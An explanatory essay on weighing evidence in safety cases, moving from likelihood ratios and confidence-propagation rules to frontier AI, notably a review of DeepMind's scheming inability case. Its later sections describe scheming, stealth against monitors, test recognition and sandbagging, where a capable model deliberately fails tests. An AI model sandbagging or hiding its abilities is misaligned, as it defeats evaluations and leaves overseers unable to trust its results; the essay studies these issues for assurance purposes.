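All four models are now well behind the best available, so current ones may do better. But Yu and colleagues scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness. A review could score well on all three and still be badly wrong about how probable the evidence would be if the claim were false.

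## From the weight of evidence to confidence in the safety case

A claim can have far better evidence than another and still be far less likely to be true. Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 1%, and an assessor finds evidence for it with a likelihood ratio of 100. The prior odds of 1 to 99 become 100 to 99, so the posterior is about 50%. Another claim has a prior of 90%, but the only evidence for it is a test report that any system could get. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the posterior stays at 90%.

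The posterior can be high even when the evidence does nothing to support the claim, as with the careless inspection team. But a reviewer who looked only at the weight of evidence might approve the first system, which is as likely to be unsafe as safe.

### Accepting evidence, then using it

Bloomfield and Rushby use weight and confidence at different stages. Assessors first accept or reject each item of evidence by comparing its weight with a threshold. After checking the logic of the whole argument and dealing with the defeaters, they estimate P(C|E) for each accepted item and carry that probability up the argument tree.

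The careful inspection team's clean report had a likelihood ratio of 3 and raised the probability of fault-free software to 0.92. Assessors who require a likelihood ratio of at least 10 would reject the report despite the high posterior. If they required only 2, they would accept it and use only the 0.92 posterior in the higher levels of the argument. That posterior depends partly on the prior of 0.80, so the prior needs its own justification.

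### Forensic scientists report only the weight

Forensic scientists also weigh evidence by comparing likelihoods, but they leave the posterior to the court. Under the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes' *ENFSI Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science* (2015), experts judge how probable their findings would be given each side's account of events. If nobody can formulate an alternative account, the experts must state that they aren't reporting on the value of the findings.

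Experts can give the likelihood ratio as a number or in words. ENFSI offers this scale as an illustration:

| Likelihood ratio | Support for the first account over the second |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 to 10 | Weak |
| 10 to 100 | Moderate |
| 100 to 1,000 | Moderately strong |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Strong |
| 10,000 to 1,000,000 | Very strong |
| Above 1,000,000 | Extremely strong |

Laboratories may choose other words and intervals, but each should use one scale for all types of evidence. Experts must also work out the likelihood ratio before choosing the words to describe it. On this scale, the careful inspection gives weak support. The 4,603 failure-free demands, with a 5% chance of a misleading record, had a ratio of 16.8, which is moderate. Further tests of the same kind could not raise the support above moderate because the ratio could not exceed 20.

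The Netherlands Forensic Institute has worked this way since 2010, according to its *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015). A newer international standard, ISO's *Forensic sciences* (2025), covers opinions based on human judgement as well as on statistical models, and includes examples of opinion scales in an annex.

In England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026) recommends that experts include a warning in their opinions that strong support for one account doesn't make it more likely than the other, because that also depends on all the other evidence. Confusing support with probability is the "prosecutor's fallacy". Safety assessors have no jury to weigh all the evidence and reach a verdict, so somebody has to supply a prior and decide whether people may use the system.

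Two of ENFSI's rules would also be useful in safety cases. Before examining an item, experts should write down the possible findings and how probable each would be under both accounts. This makes it harder to adjust their expectations to fit the result. If they already know the result, a colleague who doesn't know it can write down the findings and probabilities instead.

ENFSI also tells experts not to change the question to suit the findings. In its example, a suspect allegedly kicked in a double-glazed window made of two distinguishable sheets of glass. The expert expects to find many fragments of both sheets on his clothes if he did, but finds only two, both matching the same sheet. The expert could now ask only whether the two fragments came from that sheet and report strong support, but this would mislead the court, because finding so little glass is improbable if he kicked in the window.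 An analyst who replaces the claim "the system is reliable" with "the system passed N tests" makes a similar change.

### Where to set the threshold

Bloomfield and Rushby don't prescribe a threshold, but they allow lower ones for less critical systems. An assessor who knows what posterior the decision requires can calculate the necessary likelihood ratio by dividing the target odds by the prior odds. For a target of 99%, or odds of 99 to 1, the results are:

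| Prior | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9,801 |
| 10% | 891 |
| 50% | 99 |
| 90% | 11 |

A fixed threshold of 100 would be much too low for the first claim and needlessly strict for the last. But if the threshold depends only on the prior, an overconfident assessor will accept weak evidence. Requiring a minimum weight as well as a target posterior reduces this danger.

The target itself should depend on what happens if the claim is false. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for the overall risk R:

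R = P(C) × R(C) + P(not-C) × R(not-C)

Here P(C) is the confidence in the claim after the evidence, and R(C) and R(not-C) are the risks if the claim is true and if it is false. Suppose a plant can tolerate a probability of 0.001 that its protection system fails on the next demand. The system's failure probability is 0.0001 if the claim is true and 0.05 if it is false. The assessors need 98.2% confidence in the claim, which from a prior of 80% requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 14. If the system would always fail when the claim is false, they need 99.91% confidence and, from the same prior, a likelihood ratio of about 280.

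This calculation works for a claim that settles the decision by itself. Claims lower in the tree need higher confidence, because doubts about them add up in the claims they support.

### Multiplying confidence and adding doubts

Suppose a parent claim C follows if subclaims S₁ to Sₙ and a side-claim W are all true. Bloomfield and Rushby originally proposed two rules for calculating confidence in C. The product rule assumes that the subclaims and the side-claim are independent:

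P(C) = P(W) × P(S₁) × … × P(Sₙ)

The other rule uses doubt, which is 1 minus confidence. The argument step fails only if at least one of the claims beneath it is false, and the probability of this can't exceed the sum of their separate doubts:

doubt(C) ≤ doubt(W) + doubt(S₁) + … + doubt(Sₙ)

Barrett and colleagues write that both rules assume independence, but the sum of doubts holds however the claims are related. It gives a minimum for the confidence, which is zero if the doubts add up to more than 1.

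With three subclaims and a side-claim, all at 99%, both rules give about 96% for the parent. If four such parents support a claim at the next level, and so on, confidence falls quickly:

| Levels of argument | Product | Sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 96% |
| 2 | 85% | 84% |
| 3 | 53% | 36% |
| 4 | 8% | 0% |

Barrett and colleagues applied the rules to a small part of a safety case for an AI system. The claim is that if someone uses AI to carry out a new type of cyberattack, the developer will detect it and take the system offline within seven days. The three subclaims are that the developer will detect the attack within a day, update the safety case within five days, and shut the system down within one day. Each subclaim has evidence and a side-claim, and the step that combines the subclaims has its own side-claim, so the assessor must supply seven probabilities.

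To reach 95% confidence in the parent claim, all seven probabilities have to be about 99.3% under either rule. If a claim starts at 50%, reaching 99.3% takes a likelihood ratio of about 140, so the evidence must have less than a 0.72% chance of appearing if the claim is false. Barrett and colleagues expect this to be extremely difficult for frontier AI. The full safety case is also much larger, and with 100 such probabilities, each would have to be 99.95%.

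Both rules can also give a more thorough argument a lower score. Adding a claim with any doubt lowers the result, so an author could raise the calculated confidence by leaving out a doubtful side-claim. For example, DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software, requires developers of more critical software to write low-level requirements between the high-level requirements and the code. The two smaller steps are easier to justify than one large one, but the product rule may give them a lower score. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors correct such results by hand. Barrett and colleagues reply that these corrections are subjective and make assessments harder to reproduce and compare.

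### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 methods for calculating confidence. Most used Bayesian networks or Dempster–Shafer theory, an extension of probability that lets people leave some of their belief uncommitted. The methods' inventors usually offered an example with a plausible result, but Graydon and Holloway knew of little evidence that any of the methods would give trustworthy results in practice. They altered the inventors' examples to see whether the results stayed plausible.

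In one example, the claim that a system is safe rests on the elimination of two hazards and a side-claim that the list of hazards is complete. With 85% confidence in the side-claim, the method gave 89.5% confidence that the system was safe. Graydon and Holloway then reduced confidence in the side-claim to 0.01%, meaning the assessor was almost certain that the list was incomplete, and the result fell only to 86.4%.

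Methods that average confidence across subclaims can also hide a weak one. If 19 subclaims have 99% confidence and one has 5%, the average is still 94%. The average can also depend on how the author divides the argument. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%. If the author splits the first into ten smaller claims, each at 95%, the average rises to 90.9% without any new evidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby respond that these methods try to judge an argument's soundness and strength in one calculation. In Assurance 2.0, assessors judge soundness first. They would never accept a side-claim in which they had 0.01% confidence, so they would reject the argument before calculating anything.

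This answers the extreme examples, but moderate doubts can still add up. Assessors might reasonably accept each of 20 independent subclaims at 90% confidence. The average is then 90%, but the probability that all 20 are true is only 12%.

### What changed in December 2025

In their December 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending the product and the sum of doubts for general use. They now choose a rule according to how the subclaims support the parent. The table shows the results of their rules for three subclaims with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%, leaving out the side-claim.

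| How the subclaims support the parent | Rule | Confidence in the parent |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and may be related in any way | Sum of doubts | 55% |
| All are needed, and are independent | Product | 61.2% |
| Each depends on the ones before it | Product of conditional probabilities | 76.1% |
| Each covers an equal share of the possible problems | Average | 85% |
| They cover 50%, 30% and 20% of the possible problems | Weighted average | 86.5% |
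| One removes every doubt that the others remove | Highest confidence | 90% |
| They remove doubts independently of each other | Product of doubts | 99.7% |

In the third row, the second and third subclaims have probabilities of 89% and 95% if the earlier ones are true. The other rows use the original three numbers, yet the results range from 55% to 99.7%. A reviewer should therefore examine the choice of rule at least as closely as the numbers.

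The new method multiplies the result by the confidence in the side-claim. In the hazard-list example, 85% confidence that the list is complete gives a result of 76.5%, and 0.01% confidence gives 0.009%. Weighting also prevents authors from gaining confidence by splitting a claim. If the ten smaller claims share the original claim's weight of 50%, each gets 5%, and the result stays at 72.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby add that dividing a test campaign into ten parts would give ten weaker pieces of evidence, so confidence in each should fall.

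The weighted average can be seriously misleading, though. In their example, one hazard accounts for 60% of the risk, another for 30%, and everything else for 10%. The assessor is 90%, 95% and 80% confident, respectively, that the system handles them, which gives 90.5% overall. If the weights are the hazards' probabilities, that is a sensible level of confidence that the system will handle whichever hazard arises. But the claim that it can handle all of them is at most 80% probable, the figure for its weakest part, and only 68% probable if the parts are independent. Since the logical check requires every subclaim to be true, assessors could approve an argument that the system can handle all the hazards, then calculate their confidence that it will handle whichever one arises.

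The new method does not make the cyberattack example easier either. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that each of the example's three steps depends on the one before, and conclude that multiplying the confidences was the right calculation. Multiplying illustrative confidences of 48%, 81% and 56% gives 22%. Each of the seven parts still requires about 99.3% confidence.

A method that avoids known counterexamples may still give untrustworthy results, which was Graydon and Holloway's broader concern. Bloomfield and Rushby report no trial of the new method by safety engineers, and they acknowledge that few participants in existing surveys were enthusiastic about numerical methods. They see the calculation as a supplement that can reveal weak claims and help developers decide where more effort is worthwhile.

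*Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025) uses three truth values instead of probabilities. Assessors mark a claim true or false only if they have strong knowledge about it, or can control it well enough to treat it as an assumption. Otherwise they mark it uncertain. If a side-claim is false or uncertain, the parent claim becomes uncertain, whatever the subclaims show.

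Hafver and colleagues give the example of a program that looks for cracks in photographs. It finds as many as human experts do in the same photographs, but experts might find more by inspecting the structure in person. Under their rule, the claim that the program is as good as a physical inspection stays uncertain until somebody resolves this doubt. The rule would also give "uncertain" instead of 86.4% for Graydon and Holloway's incomplete hazard list. But the rule treats small and large doubts alike, so it doesn't show which remaining doubt is worth the most effort. Hafver and colleagues haven't yet tested it on a real case.

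### Counting the doubts removed

Eliminative argumentation also avoids assigning a probability to each claim. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed it at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, drawing on Francis Bacon's idea that a hypothesis gains support as people rule out reasons why it might be false. Developers list the defeaters for a claim and try to eliminate each one. If they eliminate four out of five, they write 4|5, which doesn't mean that the claim has an 80% probability of being true.

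The method makes developers look for ways the claim could be false, without requiring them to estimate a prior or P(E|not-C). For the report that a protection system "passed N tests", those ways might include ignored failures and an unsound oracle.

However, the count doesn't show how important each doubt is. Suppose an assessor is 80% confident in a claim and divides the remaining 20% among three doubts, with 15 percentage points for a bad oracle, 3 for the wrong software version and 2 for a faulty log. Eliminating the last two gives a score of 2|3, but by Bayes' rule confidence rises only to 80/95, or 84%. Eliminating only the oracle problem gives a lower score, 1|3, but raises confidence to 80/85, or 94%. Developers could also improve their score by splitting a doubt that is easy to eliminate into several.

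Barrett and colleagues leave open whether eliminating a defeater should increase confidence or only restore it to its earlier level. Under Bayes' rule, the answer seems to depend on whether the assessor had already allowed for the defeater. In the oracle example, the assessor had allowed for it in the original 80%, so eliminating it raises confidence. If the assessor had overlooked the oracle, noticing the problem should first have lowered confidence, and eliminating it would bring confidence back up.

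### Would the test have exposed the error?

In the philosopher Deborah Mayo's account, a claim passes a severe test if the result fits the claim and the test would very probably have produced a worse fit if the claim were false. A report that leaves out failures does not meet this requirement.

A single planned test of 4,603 demands without a failure does much better. A system with a pfd of 0.001 or higher would have had at least a 99% chance of failing it, so the claim that the pfd is below 0.001 has passed with a severity of 99%. The same record is a less severe test of more ambitious claims, with a severity of 90% for a pfd below 0.0005 and only 37% for a pfd below 0.0001.

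Severity resembles a low P(E|not-C), but Mayo doesn't average over the ways a claim might be false. If the oracle misses every failure, the test has no chance of exposing an unreliable system, however unlikely such an oracle is. The engineers therefore need to test the oracle separately. An assessor using likelihoods can instead give the bad oracle a probability, such as the 5% used earlier, and include it in the calculation.

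Stopping rules also affect the two approaches differently. A plan to extend the test after a first or second failure lowers the severity of a pass from 99% to about 98%, but it doesn't change the likelihood ratio for a complete record.

Because severity uses no prior, it can't give the probability that a claim is true. In the earlier disease example, a healthy person had a 90% chance of testing negative, so when someone tests positive, the claim that they have the disease passes a fairly severe test. But the probability that they have it is only about 9%, because the disease is rare. Mayo distinguishes how well people have tested a claim from how probable it is, and objects to treating the frequency of a disease in a population as the probability that a particular person has it.

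A regulator who licenses many systems can't ignore that frequency. If reliable systems were as rare among those submitted as the disease is in that example, and the test were equally accurate, about 91% of the systems that passed would be unreliable.

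## Weighing test results in safety cases for frontier AI

Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, have started to write safety cases too. Much of their evidence comes from tests of dangerous abilities, where the reassuring result is that the model fails. Researchers call an argument built on such results an inability argument. If the model can't cause the harm, nobody has to show that it wouldn't try. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024) sets out a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks.

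Google DeepMind published an inability argument about its model Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes what a team of six outsiders found when they reviewed the argument using Assurance 2.0, including its method of weighing evidence. The six each worked about a day a week for three months, about four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft, but the team otherwise relied on published documents.

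Bloomfield, who co-invented Assurance 2.0, helped to design the review. This is a reason to be a little cautious about the paper's praise of the method and to take its criticisms more seriously.

### What DeepMind argued

The DeepMind case is about scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. DeepMind argued that a model would need two abilities to cause severe harm this way. One is stealth (acting without overseers noticing) at the level of the most skilled humans. The other is basic situational awareness, which includes knowing and being able to use facts about itself and its deployment. DeepMind then used five stealth tests and eleven situational-awareness tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

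The argument is easier to support because it claims only that the model lacks at least one of the two capabilities. Suppose an assessor is 80% confident that the model lacks stealth and 80% confident that it lacks situational awareness. If the two doubts are independent, the probability that it lacks at least one is 96%. But the doubts may have a common cause, such as the possibility that the model underperforms on every test. If that possibility accounts for half of each 20% doubt, the probability falls to 89%.

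The reviewers also argued that either ability alone might be enough for a model to cause severe harm. A model with stealth but no situational awareness could do so if its users supplied the missing information, and one with situational awareness but no stealth might persuade employees to relax their oversight. The reviewers therefore wanted DeepMind to show that the model had neither ability. If there is an independent 20% chance that the model has each ability, the probability that it has neither is only 64%.

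DeepMind had derived the need for exceptional stealth from the claim that humans under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. The reviewers looked for counterexamples and considered two especially clear, neither of which required stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million.

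The second example falls short of the reviewers' own definition of severe harm, which starts at $1 billion in losses, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Both examples were also accidents, while the text of DeepMind's paper is about scheming. The CrowdStrike example still contradicts the claim about humans as DeepMind worded it. It also counts against DeepMind's main claim, which covered any severe harm from a misaligned model, not just harm from scheming. The reviewers recommended narrowing the main claim or adding arguments that cover the other routes to harm.

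### Five grades and no numbers

Two of the reviewers weighed the test results by asking, for each claim, whether the results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They considered whether the tasks captured the ability in question, whether the results reliably showed poor performance on those tasks, and whether poor performance implied that the model would lack the ability in deployment.

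The likelihood ratio is based on this comparison, but the reviewers reported no ratios. They considered the likelihoods highly subjective, and the results weren't independent because the tests overlapped. The main disagreements were also about what the tasks measured and whether the results carried over to deployment, which a more precise calculation wouldn't settle. Instead, the reviewers graded the evidence as strong, moderate or weak confirmation, as mixed or neutral, or as disconfirmation. These grades describe the weight of the evidence, not the probability of the claim.

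| Claim | Grade |
|---|---|
| The stealth tasks reflect the stealth needed for real scheming | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro does worse than humans on the stealth tasks | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| A model that fails the situational-awareness tasks lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro fails the situational-awareness tasks | Moderate |
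| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak |

The test results gave moderate support to claims about performance on the tasks, and weak support to the claims about the model's abilities that DeepMind needed for deployment. The same results can support the two kinds of claim to different degrees. As an invented example, suppose a model that can't reliably do the tasks fails the tests with probability 0.95, and one that can do them fails with probability 0.1. The likelihood ratio for "the model can't reliably do these tasks" is then 9.5, which raises a prior of 50% to about 90%.

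The counterclaim to "the model lacks this ability in deployment" covers more possibilities. The model might have the ability only with extra tools or long-term memory, or use it only in situations unlike the tests. If such models would fail the tests half the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.5, or 1.9, and failing the tests raises the same prior only to 66%.

The claim that "Gemini 2.5 Pro fails the situational-awareness tasks" gets only moderate support, even though DeepMind observed the failures directly, because it is about what the model reliably does, and a better set-up might have produced better results. The reviewers also considered the pass mark for these tests arbitrary, and the human scores used for comparison in the stealth tests were few and noisy.

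In assessing the narrow claims, the reviewers judged the failures only moderately more likely if the model lacks the tested behaviours than if it is bad at using tools. This comparison is weak because a model that fails through poor tool use also lacks the tested behaviours. Poor tool use is therefore not a counterclaim to the narrow claims, and it matters only for the broader claim that the model lacks situational awareness.

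### Eleven tests that amount to about three

In nine of the eleven situational-awareness tests, the model could complete its task only if it noticed and changed a restriction in its working environment. The other two involved repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs. The reviewers concluded that DeepMind had about three distinct tests.

Suppose a model's failure on one test has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of the claim that the model lacks the ability. Eleven independent failures would give a combined ratio of 2¹¹, or 2,048, and raise a prior of 50% to 99.95%. Three would give a ratio of 8 and raise the same prior to 89%. The nine similar tests are probably worth a little more than one, because repetition makes a chance failure less likely to mislead. But if the model fails one of them because it stops too early, it will probably fail the other eight for the same reason.

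The tests also covered only part of what DeepMind meant by situational awareness, which consists of knowing facts about language models and their deployment, using those facts, and seeking new information. The reviewers found that the tests mainly measured one way of using such facts. Most of the tests ran in a single session, so they could miss awareness that builds up as a deployed system stores information from earlier work.

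The reviewers found two of the five stealth tests informative because they tested concealment and the avoidance of monitoring fairly directly. A third required strategy over many steps, so a model could fail it because of poor planning rather than poor stealth. The remaining two depended heavily on other things, such as persuasion and how rushed the human overseers were.

The paper is inconsistent about those last two tests. When the reviewers weigh the evidence, they treat the results as barely informative, but in a separate argument against DeepMind's case, they count the same results as weak evidence that the model has the ability. On Good's measure, the first treatment gives the results a weight close to zero and the second gives them a negative weight. The five grades may have made this inconsistency hard to notice, because they include three degrees of support but only one grade for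 evidence against a claim.

### Models that can't and models that don't

A model can produce the same test results whether it lacks an ability or has it but doesn't show it. A model that has the ability may not show it because it lacks some other skill the test requires, or because the testers gave it poor instructions or tools. It may also underperform because it recognises the test, which AI researchers call sandbagging.

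If a capable model fails because it lacks persistence or skill with tools, it may be safe for now, but not for the reason the safety case gives. The reason matters because developers are working hard to improve those skills. The reviewers called this a fundamental concern, since many of the abilities that would invalidate the case also make a product more useful. They wanted DeepMind to explain which observations would show that the case was no longer valid.

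Sandbagging is harder to deal with because it can affect every test at once. Suppose again that a model without the ability fails with probability 0.95 and one that has the ability and uses it fails with probability 0.1. A capable model that deliberately underperforms also fails with probability 0.95. The likelihood ratio then depends on what share of capable models would underperform:

| Share of capable models that underperform | P(E\|not-C) | Likelihood ratio |
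|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 9.5 |
| 10% | 0.19 | 5.1 |
| 25% | 0.31 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 0.53 | 1.8 |
| 100% | 0.95 | 1.0 |

As with a faulty test oracle, running more tests can't raise the likelihood ratio above a limit set by the probability that a capable model would fail them all anyway.

A cautious reviewer of a reactor test can compare a system that meets the target with one that just misses it, since worse systems are less likely to pass. This doesn't work for tests of stealth and situational awareness, because a moderately capable model might reveal its ability while a more capable one might recognise the test and fail on purpose. The reviewers conclude that such tests will work only for a limited time, because a sufficiently stealthy model will defeat a test for stealth.

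They also see a circularity in DeepMind's argument. A model can't deliberately fail a test unless it has some awareness that it is being tested. DeepMind could trust the results if it already knew that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked situational awareness, but the tests were supposed to establish that.

A defender of DeepMind could reply that the model would have had to underperform on 16 tests without being detected, which would be hard for a 2025 model. This is a good reason to put the share of underperforming models near the top of the table. But it relies on background knowledge about models of that generation, so DeepMind would have to make the argument again for each new generation. The reviewers list the absence of a "proof" that the model wasn't sandbagging among the gaps in the case. That standard is too high, because this evidence can only make sandbagging less probable.

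Behavioural tests of alignment, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend, have a similar problem. In these tests the reassuring result is good behaviour, and a model that recognises the test may behave better than it would in use.

### Was the weighing worthwhile?

The two reviewers who weighed the evidence found that the process made them examine it from different angles, but that its outputs were "not directly useful". They advise other reviewers to try the process if time permits.

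A likely reason is that DeepMind hadn't said how confident anyone needed to be in its claims, and the reviewers hadn't assessed confidence in the case as a whole because too many doubts about its logic remained. A grade of "weak" can't settle a decision without a threshold. But it does suggest that the evidence was far from sufficient for a critical deployment, given that the small AI safety argument in Barrett's earlier study needed about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven parts.

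Some of the review's findings also didn't depend on a formal method. Each member read the case and wrote down doubts before the structured analysis began, and those lists already included many of the later findings. Members with more experience of AI and safety assurance listed more of these findings. A few points from the first reading did not appear in the structured analysis, including the objection that DeepMind treated scheming ability as all-or-nothing when it may be partial.

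The reviewers list 20 defeaters and mark 10 of them as ones DeepMind had already noted, including sandbagging, unrepresentative tasks, the noisy human scores and the possibility that AI systems would get weaker oversight than employees do. They object that DeepMind still expected its case to hold in the near future, but did not estimate the remaining risks or explain why they were acceptable.

It's also unclear whether DeepMind used the case to decide on deployment or meant it as research. The reviewers judged it by the standards for a deployment decision, such as whether it included a structured log of hazards and a target for acceptable risk. If it was research, the criticisms based on those standards matter much less, but the weak grades still apply because the tests support the claims to the same degree whatever DeepMind intended. The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually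 explicit argument and releasing its tests, and said that the gaps reflected the state of the whole field.

### Safety cases during training

DeepMind's case was about using a finished model inside the company, whereas OpenAI proposed starting during training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how difficult it would be to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

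Under OpenAI's guidelines, another member of staff must look for weaknesses in the safety case, independently assess the risk and write a dissenting report, according to 卜 (Bu) in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, published by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The training team must respond. Senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice internally.

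The dissenting report is a good place to consider the counterclaim. Bloomfield and Rushby's countercase has a similar purpose, and the team that reviewed DeepMind's case wrote three countercases. A dissenter could estimate how probable each test result in the safety case would be if the training had gone wrong. This would work better if the dissenter made the estimates before seeing the results, as ENFSI asks of forensic scientists.

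The guidelines also tell developers to track whether models recognise tests and change their behaviour in response. This would help them estimate the share of capable models that underperform. Finding that models often recognise tests doesn't prove that they underperform, but it makes it harder to keep P(E|not-C) low, where P(E|not-C) is the probability of seeing the same evidence if the claim were false.

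By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described several layers of protection. The company keeps models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely during internal use, and adds protections against misuse and misalignment before public release. A safety case based on these layers doesn't depend entirely on the model's inability to cause harm, but it needs evidence that a single weakness can't defeat several of them at once.

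In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (2026), Long, a doctoral student in the University of York's safety assurance community, doubts that borrowing from safety engineering will be straightforward. An assessor begins by deciding what belongs to the system and what belongs to its environment. If the boundary is too narrow, the safety case will miss risks the developer is responsible for, and if it is too wide, the developer has to deal with risks it can't control. Long argues that applying such steps to advanced AI soon raises unsolved scientific questions in agent foundations, a theoretical field that studies how intelligent agents work.

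The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case couldn't tell whether the "AI model" in its main claim was only the language model or also included its tools, memory and safeguards. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. Because the claim is vague, the counterclaim is too, so an assessor can't estimate how probable the test results would be if the counterclaim were true.

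### Claims too vague to test

Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

Cotra therefore thinks that talk of auditing safety cases is premature and that the greater need is for more evidence. Outside investigators should form hypotheses about the risk, look for creative ways to test them, and publish as much of the evidence as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and judge the investigators' work.

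This is compatible with comparing likelihoods, which also requires a specific hypothesis and some idea of what one would observe if it were false. If a company reports only that its model "performed well on alignment tests", a reader can't estimate P(E|not-C), the probability of that evidence if the safety claim were false. To do that, the reader would need to know how the tests worked, whether the company had trained the model on similar ones, and how many results the company left out.

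Cotra concedes that investigators can't publish everything. When METR, the independent evaluator where Cotra works, investigated an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, it described its methods but withheld its prompts and code. Full publication can also make evidence from a test less useful, because later models may recognise the test more easily if its details end up in their training data.

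Giving trusted outsiders access avoids some of this problem. METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, and the team that examined DeepMind's case says it had more limited contact with DeepMind than METR had with Anthropic. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

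### Evidence beyond test scores

Running more tests of the same kind does little to show whether a model lacks an ability or just isn't displaying it. The reviewers argue more generally that testing a system without examining its internal workings can't provide enough assurance for highly critical decisions, where safety engineers may demand failure probabilities of around one in a billion. They suggest other kinds of evidence, including techniques for bringing out hidden abilities and methods for examining a model's internal states.

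Training a model further on the task can bring out a hidden ability. A model that already has the ability should improve quickly, while one that lacks it should improve slowly or not at all. In the table row where 25% of capable models underperform, the likelihood ratio is 3.0. If further training would expose 80% of those underperforming models, and the model being tested still fails after it, the ratio rises to 7.8. A model that succeeds after the extra training is harder to interpret, because the training may have taught it the ability.

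Another source of evidence is a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Suppose that when a model deliberately underperforms, its chain of thought shows this 90% of the time. A clean chain of thought then has a likelihood ratio of about 10 in favour of the model not underperforming. If the chain of thought shows it only half the time, the ratio is 2.

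This evidence seems to have become less reliable in some of the newest models. In their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers dismissed by OpenAI, mention a drop in chain-of-thought monitorability in the company's Astra-class models. Korbak had worked on finding the cause. The three had earlier helped start a position paper that called the ability to monitor chains of thought a "fragile" opportunity.

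Interpretability researchers try to read a model's internal activity directly. In principle, this could show that a model has recognised a test, or that it encodes the correct answer to a question it gets wrong, even if neither appears in its written output. Current tools can help with monitoring, but they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main evidence in a safety case.

All three methods need a known success rate, such as the 80% assumed for further training. Researchers can measure this rate on models they have deliberately trained to underperform, because they know which abilities those models have. But a model that learned to underperform during ordinary training might do it differently, and the methods might miss it. Good results on the deliberately trained models would have the same weakness as validating a test oracle only against the previous version of a system.

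Failures in real use provide a different kind of check. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the pre-deployment tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access, built new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited access. The case shows that OpenAI's tests could miss unsafe behaviour, but one case can't show how often they do.

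OpenAI's training guidelines could help assessors estimate P(E|not-C), the probability that the same evidence would appear if the safety claim were false. Bu reports that they require tamper-proof records of how models behave in training, testing and internal use, and public findings after serious incidents. If each investigation also listed the tests the model had passed beforehand, assessors could begin to estimate this probability from past incidents. The estimate would still leave out unsafe models that nobody had caught.
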